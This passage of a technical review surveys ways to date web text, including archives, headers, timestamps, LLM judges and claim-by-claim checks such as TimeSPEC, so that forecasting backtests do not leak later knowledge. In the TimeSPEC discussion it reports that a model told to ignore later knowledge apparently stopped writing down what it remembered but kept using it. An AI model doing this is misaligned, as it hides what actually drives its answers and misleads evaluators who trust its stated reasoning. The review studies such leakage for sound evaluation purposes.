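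A false date that looks possible is harder to find. While counting headers by year, Thompson noticed far too many from 2005. The excess came from a single value, 24 April 2005 at 04:29:37, which appeared on 378,330 entries from more than 31,000 domains, mostly in Russia, Ukraine and other former Soviet countries. He suspected a fault in Common Crawl's process but could not find it. Server software common in those countries could also explain the pattern. These entries make up about 0.07% of the headers, but filtering by Last-Modified would admit them all for any as-of date after April 2005. Thompson found the error because so many pages had exactly the same false time, and he would have missed the same number of false dates spread over several years.

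Most errors in the Last-Modified header seem to make a page look too new, which leads the evaluator to discard text but doesn't leak anything. SalahEldeen and Nelson report that many servers deliberately send recent dates so that search engines will keep returning. Filtering by Last-Modified would therefore be fairly safe, though it would discard nearly the whole corpus. The header could still be useful as a second check, to reject pages with a publication date before the as-of date but a Last-Modified date after it. Thompson (2024) released the headers for one crawl in *Augmented index for Common Crawl August 2019, with Last-Modified timestamps*, so others can try this without downloading the pages.

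### Faults in archived pages

A web archive usually stores a page's main document, images and scripts separately, often at different times, and reassembles them when somebody opens the page. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (2014) gives the example of a weather forecast that the Internet Archive captured on 9 December 2004. The archive labels the whole page with that one time, although the embedded parts have their own capture times.

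Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel found in *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015) that at most 38.7% of the archived pages they examined combined parts that could have existed together at the labelled time, and at most 17.9% also had no missing parts. Filling the gaps from several archives made pages slightly more complete but less consistent in time.

An archived page can combine files captured at different times, but this has little effect on most text. The words of an ordinary article are in the main page, which the archive captured in a single response, so a chart from the wrong year doesn't change them. The exception is a page that uses a script to load its text from a separate file, because the archive may combine an old page with a newer version of that file.

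Archived pages can also load material from the live web. Lerner, Kohno and Roesner showed in *Rewriting History* (2017) that outsiders could exploit this. A 2011 copy of the Reuters home page still requested content from a domain that nobody owned, so they bought the domain and used it to replace a headline and images for everyone who viewed the copy. They stress that most such attacks change what viewers see, not the archive's stored data. The Wayback Machine has since blocked many of them and begun showing when it captured each part of a page. But Kirchner and colleagues found in 2025 that seven of eight archives still let a website's owner alter the appearance of its archived pages after capture. The eighth keeps only static content.

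How much these faults matter depends on whether the evaluator extracts text from the server's stored response or from the page as a browser displays it.

| Fault | Text from the stored response | Text from the page in a browser |
|---|---|---|
| Images or styles from another time | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Article text loaded from a separate file | Missing | May be newer than the label |
| Content from the live web | Unaffected | May be newer than the label |
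| The archive's own banner | Unaffected | Adds stray text and dates |
| Archive substitutes a later copy | Newer than requested | Newer than requested |
| Crawler captured a paywall or error page | Article missing | Article missing |

The stored response is clearly the safer source. Outsiders can download it from Common Crawl, but most other archives do not publish their WARC files, and only some offer raw copies of single pages. That makes it hard to verify that a copy has stayed the same. Aturban and colleagues opened each of 16,627 archived pages from 17 archives 39 times over about 14 months and computed a hash every time. 88% of the pages produced more than one hash. The hash also covered images, scripts and some server headers, and one page chose its banner image at random, so a changed hash doesn't show that an archive rewrote the article.

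### Pages that no archive has

The Wayback Machine had at least one copy of about 72% of the addresses in a sample described in the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026). Another 18% were still online but had no copy there, and the remaining 10% had disappeared. Coverage of usable text is lower, because the analysis relied on the servers' status codes and did not check the pages' contents. Coverage also varies by type of site. SalahEldeen and Nelson cite an earlier study in which it ranged from 16% to 79% across four samples.

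A backtest needs a copy from before the as-of date, but the 72% figure includes any archived page, even one first copied last week. Nobody seems to have measured how many pages in a training corpus have an early enough copy. Discarding pages without one would bias the corpus towards popular sites, which archives crawl more often.

Gaps in archive coverage may grow for recent news and discussion. Reddit announced in August 2025 that it would block the Internet Archive from most of its site because AI companies had used archived copies to collect its data. Common Crawl also introduced an Opt-Out Registry in 2025, according to the Common Crawl Foundation's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). Publishers have understandable reasons for refusing to be archived, but each refusal removes evidence that would reveal later edits. Refusals by news publishers matter most, since their articles often contain the answers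 to forecasting questions.

### Trusted timestamps and signed provenance

Crawlers and publishers could spare future evaluators much of this work by recording reliable dates now. One way is to obtain a *trusted timestamp*, using the procedure defined in the internet standard RFC 3161. A crawler computes the hash of a document and sends only the hash to an independent timestamping authority. The authority adds the current time, signs the two together and returns the result. Anyone with the document can later recompute the hash and check the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the document existed in exactly that form by the stated time, and the crawler could not have backdated it without the authority's help.

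An independent timestamp gives the same kind of limit on a page's date as an archive's capture date, but doesn't require trusting the archive. Aturban and colleagues mention a television host whose lawyers claimed in 2018 that somebody had tampered with her old blog or its archived copies. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its copies, but it had no independent record to prove it. A timestamp from the day of capture would have provided one.

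Timestamping would take few resources even for billions of pages. A crawler can hash each document, combine the hashes in pairs to make new hashes, and repeat until only one is left. This structure is called a *Merkle tree*, and a timestamp on the final hash covers every document in it.

Some people have proposed storing such hashes on a public blockchain, where nobody can easily change them. Nelson (2018), in *Blockchain Can Not Be Used To Verify Replayed Archived Web Pages*, argues that this would not work for pages as archives display them. The unstable hashes in the study by Aturban, Nelson and colleagues show why, because a permanent record of a hash is useless if the page produces a different hash the next time somebody opens it. The crawler would have to timestamp the stored response instead.

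*Signed provenance* adds information about who made a document. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A publisher attaches a record of a file's origin and edits, and signs it so that others can detect later tampering. A newspaper that signed every revision of an article would give evaluators a much better edit history than a single modification date. But a signature proves only who vouches for a date, and a publisher can sign a false date unless the record includes a timestamp from an independent authority. Text extraction would normally remove the record, so a corpus builder would have to check it beforehand and store the result.

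Neither method can confirm the date of old text. A timestamp made today on a page labelled 2019 proves only that the page existed by today. Signing a publisher's whole back catalogue now has the same limit, because the signatures would also cover any sentences that editors have added since publication.

### The methods compared

Processing time matters because Common Crawl collects 2 to 4 billion pages a month, according to Vaughan's *Observations and Measurements of HTTP/2 During Large-Scale Web Crawls*. Looking up 3 billion addresses in an outside archive at ten a second would take more than nine years, but running htmldate is much faster. Its speed was about 36 millionths of a second for a 16-kilobyte page when turbohtml's developers measured it, so one processor would get through 3 billion such pages in about 30 hours. Real pages are often larger and messier, but even a hundred times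 the work would be manageable on many machines.

| Method | What it bounds | Coverage | Known error | Cost for a large corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archived copy | Latest possible date of all text in the copy | 72% of one sample had a copy from any date | The archive may return a later copy than requested | Years of lookups in outside archives; low within Common Crawl |
| Comparison of copies | Period in which a sentence appeared | Pages with copies from before and after the edit | Rewording causes false alarms; edits before the first copy stay hidden | Up to about 15 copies to open for each sentence, even on heavily archived pages |
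| Carbon Date | Latest possible date of the address's first appearance, not of its current text | 76% of 1,200 addresses | Correct day for only 33% | High, with several outside services to query per page |
| htmldate | No firm limit; it finds the publisher's claimed date | 93% to 99% of pages with a clear date | 8% to 9% of extracted dates are wrong, and later edits stay hidden | Low |
| Date in the address | Usually the earliest possible date of the page | Mainly news sites | Unaffected by edits | Very low |
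| Last-Modified header | Latest possible date of the text, if accurate | 17% of pages, with about 2% giving an earlier year | 70% repeat the crawl time; 0.07% had one false date in 2005 | Very low |
| Trusted timestamp | Latest possible date of an exact copy | Only documents that somebody timestamped at the time | Cannot date older text | Very low with a Merkle tree |
| Signed provenance | Who vouches for a date and an edit history | Only publishers that adopt it | The signer can give a false date | Low, if the builder checks before extracting text |

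## Finding later knowledge in the text itself

An archive capture gives the latest date a text could have been written, and the text's contents can give the earliest, because nobody can report an event before it happens. If a page dated March 2023 reports the result of an election held in November 2024, at least part of the page is 20 months newer than its label, and an evaluator can prove this without an archive.

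If a page mentions an event from after its labeled date, the label is wrong. A page without such a mention may still have been written after that date, as a guide to pruning roses could be, but pages like that rarely matter for forecasting. Pages that hint at a later event without naming it are the difficult cases.

### Matching a dated list

The easiest method uses a list of names, terms and events, each with the earliest date at which anyone could have written about it. A program searches every document for these entries and compares the latest date among the matches with the document's date label. A text that contains "COVID-19", for example, was written in February 2020 or later. talkie's classifier for anachronistic phrases uses a similar idea. The 2,344 dated events that *A Language Model from 1913* uses to test models could serve as a starting list, though they omit most of the minor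 treaties and company results that forecasting questions cover.

People write about many events before they happen. An article from 2021 can mention the 2024 election, so the list should contain the election's result rather than the election itself. Inventions have no single date. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) asked models whether particular US presidents could have used particular inventions. They left out presidents who served between an invention and its first use in the White House. A list for dating text should use the date of invention, since newspapers can report an invention immediately.

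### Guessing the date from the language

Wording can reveal a text's age even when the text names no event. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares two explanations of blood flow. A medical textbook from 1888 uses the phrase "real cause", while a modern language model uses "primary driver". All the words in the model's answer existed in 1888, but the phrase "primary driver" was rare before 1960.

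Researchers trained a model to date short passages, using 2,000 from each decade from the 1700s to the 2020s. For passages from 1831 to 1930 by authors not in its training data, its error was 16.7 years, on a measure that also penalises vague estimates. If a passage is labelled 1880 but the model dates it to 1907, the researchers check how the model dates genuine passages of similar length from around 1880, because it may date many of those too late as well.

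This method is far too coarse for most web pages, which may be edited within months of publication. But it could help with historical corpora, where a gap as large as the 175 years in TypewriterLM's misdated House journal should be easy to detect.

Older methods were less precise. According to *Automatic Classification of Arabic Literature into Historical Eras* (2026), in 2011 Kumar and colleagues reduced the median error in dating texts from 50 years to 23, using books and Wikipedia biographies. For news, *BiTimeBERT* (2022) describes a model trained to predict an article's date to the year, month or day, and notes that coarser dates are easier to predict. *Towards Effective Time-Aware Language Representation* (2024) reports that training with dates given to the month usually worked best.

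Dating to the day requires checking facts against sources. For *LEAF* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, experts checked the dates of 500 events. The dates from automated news retrieval were right for 305 events and let in later information for 43. After two AI agents checked the dates, 405 were right and 8 let in later information, five of them by one day. A one-day error matters little for LEAF's forecasts, which look three or seven days ahead.

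Models that date whole texts have other weaknesses. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026), a study of Greek papyri, points out that a model using only the text would date a first-century copy of Homer by Homer's language. Similarly, one sentence added later to a long 2017 article would hardly change the estimate. The papyrus model was also trained on editors' estimates, which often span a century, so it reproduces their conventions. A model trained on the dates shown on web pages would likewise learn the errors in those dates.

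Style is also easy to imitate. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 passages from 1905 to 1914. A model that estimates when text was written placed GPT-4o-mini's output in that period about as accurately as the output of a model trained only on old text, even though GPT-4o-mini still knew about the rest of the twentieth century.

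### A language model as judge

A language model can recognise a later event without a list of events to look for. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put a language model between forecasting agents and the live web as a judge. The judge is given the question and its answer, and blocks anything that reveals the answer or carries a date after the as-of date. They argue that no single date can describe a page such as Yahoo Finance's price history for Apple, because its table grows while its address and indexed date stay the same.

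On 61 past questions, the judge lowered five models' scores by 25 to 37 points out of 100. Chai and colleagues also compared 300 of its decisions with labels assigned without knowledge of those decisions.

| Text checked | Leaks blocked | Leaks missed | Good text blocked | Good text kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 24 | 2 | 4 | 120 |
| Full pages | 41 | 0 | 14 | 95 |

The judge caught 92% of the leaks in search results and all of those in full pages. Only 41 full pages had leaks, however, so the true miss rate for full pages could be as high as 7%. A quarter of the full pages it blocked were harmless. Its F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms, were 0.89 for search results and 0.85 for full pages, slightly higher than the 0.82 that El Lahib and colleagues report for their judge on pages that reveal the answer.

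One of the missed leaks was a misdated search result. The question was which film would top the weekly US box office chart on 19 March 2026. The result was dated April 2019, but its text listed *Hoppers* as the top film of 13 to 15 March 2026. The judge overlooked both the later date and the fact that the chart reflects the previous weekend. A simple search of the text for years after 2019 would have caught the leak.

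The good pages it blocked included a *Variety* article, published two days before the Oscar nominations were announced, predicting that *Bugonia* would be nominated for Best Picture. Chai and colleagues accept such errors because an agent that loses one page can usually find similar evidence elsewhere, but a single leaked answer makes the forecast worthless.

Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, object that a judge shown the answer may discard valid evidence for it. Their judge receives only the search result and the as-of date. They tested four models on 300 questions without search, with date-filtered search, and with the judge added. Adding the judge lowered scores by 12.7 to 16.4 points, but the models still scored 10.7 to 18.6 points higher than without search. Even the smallest reduction was larger than the 11-point spread among the 27 model configurations in their main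 benchmark.

The reduction overstates the leakage, because the judge, which kept only 40% to 43% of the results, discarded schedules and speculation that a forecaster could fairly have used. In an audit of 10,000 results that had passed the judge, 137 (1.37%) still reported later facts. People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 others. A forecast can draw on up to 20 results, of which the judge would keep about eight. If the leaks are spread evenly, roughly one forecast in ten would have a later fact in its results, though often one that doesn't reveal the answer.

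Comparing dates is probably no longer the hard part for these judges. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) found that GPT-4.1 put five events in the right order only 45% of the time, while GPT-5, given enough time to reason, ordered every list of presidents correctly. Models also identified simple anachronisms more than 90% of the time, but missed more when they had to compare several people's lifetimes. The *Hoppers* error suggests that it is harder to notice which facts have a date and to know what they imply.

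### Checking a forecast claim by claim

Filtering the documents doesn't stop a forecaster from using what it learned in training. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, therefore check the forecaster's written reasoning. A language model splits the reasoning into claims, each stating one fact that makes sense on its own. A claim's date is the earliest time it was public knowledge or followed from public knowledge. The claim is leaked if that date falls after the as-of date.

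The original version of the paper sorts claims into seven types and a revised version into nine, but both treat them in three ways.

| Kind of claim | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Definition or stable background | The Supreme Court has nine justices | Safe, with no search |
| Event, figure or publication | A company's revenue for 2019 | Find when it became public |
| The outcome or its consequences | The Court ruled 6–3 | Leaked, with no search |

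Between 30% and 50% of claims need no search. For the rest, the relevant date is when the fact became public, which can be later than the period it describes. For example, a basketball player's scoring average for the 2018–19 season became final in April 2019. The method treats a vague date such as "2023" as 31 December 2023, so it is more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a leak.

Some leaked claims hardly affect the forecast, so Zhang and colleagues weight each claim by its *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory. They give the model different subsets of the claims and record how much the forecast changes when they add each one. The Shapley value φᵢ is the average change from adding claim i, over every order in which the claims could be added. The leaked share of the reasoning is then

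leaked share = Σ |φᵢ|·ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|,

where ℓᵢ is 1 if claim i is leaked and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose a model forecasts 50% with no claims, 60% with claim A, 80% with claim B and 85% with both. Adding A raises the forecast by 10 points if it comes first and by 5 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 7.5. For B, the increases are 30 and 25, so its value is 27.5. If only B is leaked, half the claims are leaked, but the leaked share of the reasoning is 27.5/35, or 79%.

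In a real example, Qwen3.5-35B had to forecast, as of 1 September 2018, whether regulators would punish Elon Musk for his tweet about taking Tesla private. Three of its seven claims described the settlement of 29 September, which the model misdated to late August. Another gave the $20 million fine. The leaked share was 46%. The checker also classed Musk's tweet of 7 August as a timeless fact, so it never checked the date. That did no harm here, but the same mistake could leave a later event undetected.

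### What TimeSPEC achieved and lost

Zhang and colleagues then built TimeSPEC, a forecasting system that removes leaked claims before giving its answer. It works in five steps:

1. A generator searches with a date filter and drafts a forecast with reasons.
2. A supervisor extracts the claims and checks their dates.
3. If any claim is leaked, a regenerator writes a new draft from the valid claims and new searches.
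4. A second supervisor checks the new draft.
5. An aggregator makes the final forecast, under instructions to use only claims that passed.

The original test used Claude Sonnet 4 on 98 Supreme Court cases, 152 basketball salaries and 100 rankings of share returns from December 2019 to June 2020. The other two systems in the table had no search.

| Task and measure | No date instruction | Told to ignore later knowledge | TimeSPEC |
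|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases: Brier score (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.201 | 0.228 |
| Court cases: leaked share | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Salaries: average error | 25.6% | 34.4% | 37.9% |
| Salaries: leaked share | 24.0% | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Shares: rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.543 | 0.523 | 0.167 |
| Shares: leaked share | 17.1% | 3.4% | 0.1% |

TimeSPEC nearly eliminated measured leakage from the share rankings, and its accuracy collapsed. A test without leakage should show such a drop, since nobody in December 2019 could have known how the pandemic would affect share prices. The court cases had almost no leakage to remove, and TimeSPEC did slightly worse on both measures there.

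The share results also show a weakness in the measure. Telling the model to ignore later knowledge cut the leaked share from 17.1% to 3.4% but hardly changed its accuracy. The most likely explanation is that the model stopped writing down what it remembered but kept using it. Li and colleagues found something similar with reasoning models. TimeSPEC's last step has the same problem, because the aggregator is a language model that still has its memory and is only instructed not to use it.

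Some of the lost accuracy may have nothing to do with leakage. In one case, TimeSPEC had to predict Kevin Durant's 2019 salary as of a week before he agreed to a contract worth $41.06 million a year. It predicted $29.5 million, which Zhang and colleagues call an honest error. But another method's reasoning included a valid claim that the league's maximum for a veteran like Durant was about $39.9 million, so a forecaster limited to earlier information could have come much closer.

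The revised paper includes a test with Qwen3.5-35B that separates the effects of searching and checking. On the share rankings, adding a date-filtered search raised the leaked proportion from 26% to 73%. TimeSPEC lowered it to 12%, but a version that checked claims without searching lowered it to 10% and did slightly better on the other two tasks. The searches used to verify dates therefore had no measurable overall benefit, though they helped in individual cases.

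Misdated text could also mislead these searches. TimeSPEC looks for the earliest reliable source for a claim, so a 2020 article labelled 2019 could make a leaked claim appear valid. The supervisor and the scoring system use the same instructions for dating claims, so both may miss the same leaks.

### Leaks that are hard to recognise

In the share rankings, the checker without search removed explicit claims about COVID-19 and Moderna's vaccine but missed subtler leaks. It kept a share price from January 2020 and a vague reference to a "vaccine development catalyst", and the model still produced a nearly perfect ranking. The same checker accepted a report of Durant's contract dated "late June 2019". The as-of date was 23 June and the news came on 30 June, so the checker couldn't tell a rumour from the announcement without another source.

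The opposite error is to mistake a prediction for a report. The *Bugonia* article named the right film because its author predicted well. Similarly, Paleka and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-4o had guessed the date of the Biden–Xi meeting from earlier news. A judge should therefore ask whether a text presents an event as having happened, and should not count a correct prediction as evidence of a false date.

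An edit that changes only an article's emphasis may add no facts that can be dated. For example, an editor in 2021 might revise a 2015 article about Wuhan by moving the mention of its virology institute from the last paragraph to the first. Every fact in the article was true in 2015, but the new order reflects the pandemic. Only a comparison with an older copy would reveal the change.

Using a second model as judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two models trained on similar text may both fail to recognise an obscure company result as later information. A judge whose training ended before an event may also miss it, unless the page gives a date. Evaluators could test for this by adding later facts, from well known to obscure, to old articles and counting how many each judge misses.

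### When filtering removes misleading evidence

Even a perfect judge can bias a test because, as Paleka and colleagues point out, removing updated articles can also remove evidence that would have misled a forecaster at the time.

Suppose ten articles about an election were available in June 2024. Four contained predictions that the eventual winner would win, and six that she would lose. After the vote, editors add the result to five of the six wrong articles but only one of the four right ones. The judge removes all six updated articles. The forecaster now sees three predictions that she will win and one that she will lose, instead of the original four and six.

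The bias arises because editors in this example update wrong articles more often than right ones. If they updated both equally often, the filter would remove evidence without changing the balance on average. Wrong articles probably need more correction, but Paleka and colleagues don't estimate the effect. A judge who knows the answer can introduce the opposite bias by removing good predictions, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. The best remedy is to replace each updated article with a copy from before the as-of date.

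### Combining captures and content

A capture date and a reported event together give a range for when the current text was completed. An evaluator can use both limits in one procedure:

1. Find the earliest trustworthy capture of the exact text. Its date is the latest possible date.
2. Find the latest event that the text reports as having happened. Its date is the earliest possible date.
3. Flag the document if its label falls outside this range.
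4. Admit the document if the capture date is on or before the as-of date, and reject it if the latest event is after the as-of date.
5. If the as-of date falls between the two, look for an older copy. If there is none, discard the text or date it by its capture, which keeps it available for tests with later as-of dates.

A date label inside the range is plausible but unproven, so evaluators should not rely on it to settle doubtful cases. If the latest event the judge identifies falls after the capture date, the judge has probably mistaken a prediction for a report, and a person should check.

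For recent news, the capture date may be enough. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) uses 17.4 million articles from Common Crawl's news collection whose claimed dates run from 1995 to 2029. It ignores those dates and treats each article as available only from the time of its crawl. In a check of 10,000 retrieved articles, none had been crawled after the cutoff. Because the crawler visits news sites often, this rule probably excludes little news published before the cutoff. But it would discard almost all older pages that nobody captured early, and an evaluator who wants to keep some of them has to rely on their content.

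Suppose a corpus contains a million such documents, of which 1%, or 10,000, are misdated. A detector catches 90% of the misdated documents and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

| | Flagged | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Misdated documents | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Correctly dated documents | 19,800 | 970,200 |

Discarding every flagged document reduces the misdated share from 1% to about 0.1%. It also removes 19,800 good documents, which make up more than two thirds of the flagged documents but only 2% of the good documents in the corpus. For most forecasting tests, the reduction is worth that loss, provided the lost documents aren't concentrated in the subjects of the questions.

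The 1,000 documents that remain are a bigger concern because they will be the subtle cases. If its errors were independent of the first's, a second detector of the same quality would leave only 100 of them, but it would also remove another 19,404 good documents. If it missed the same documents as the first, all 1,000 would remain.
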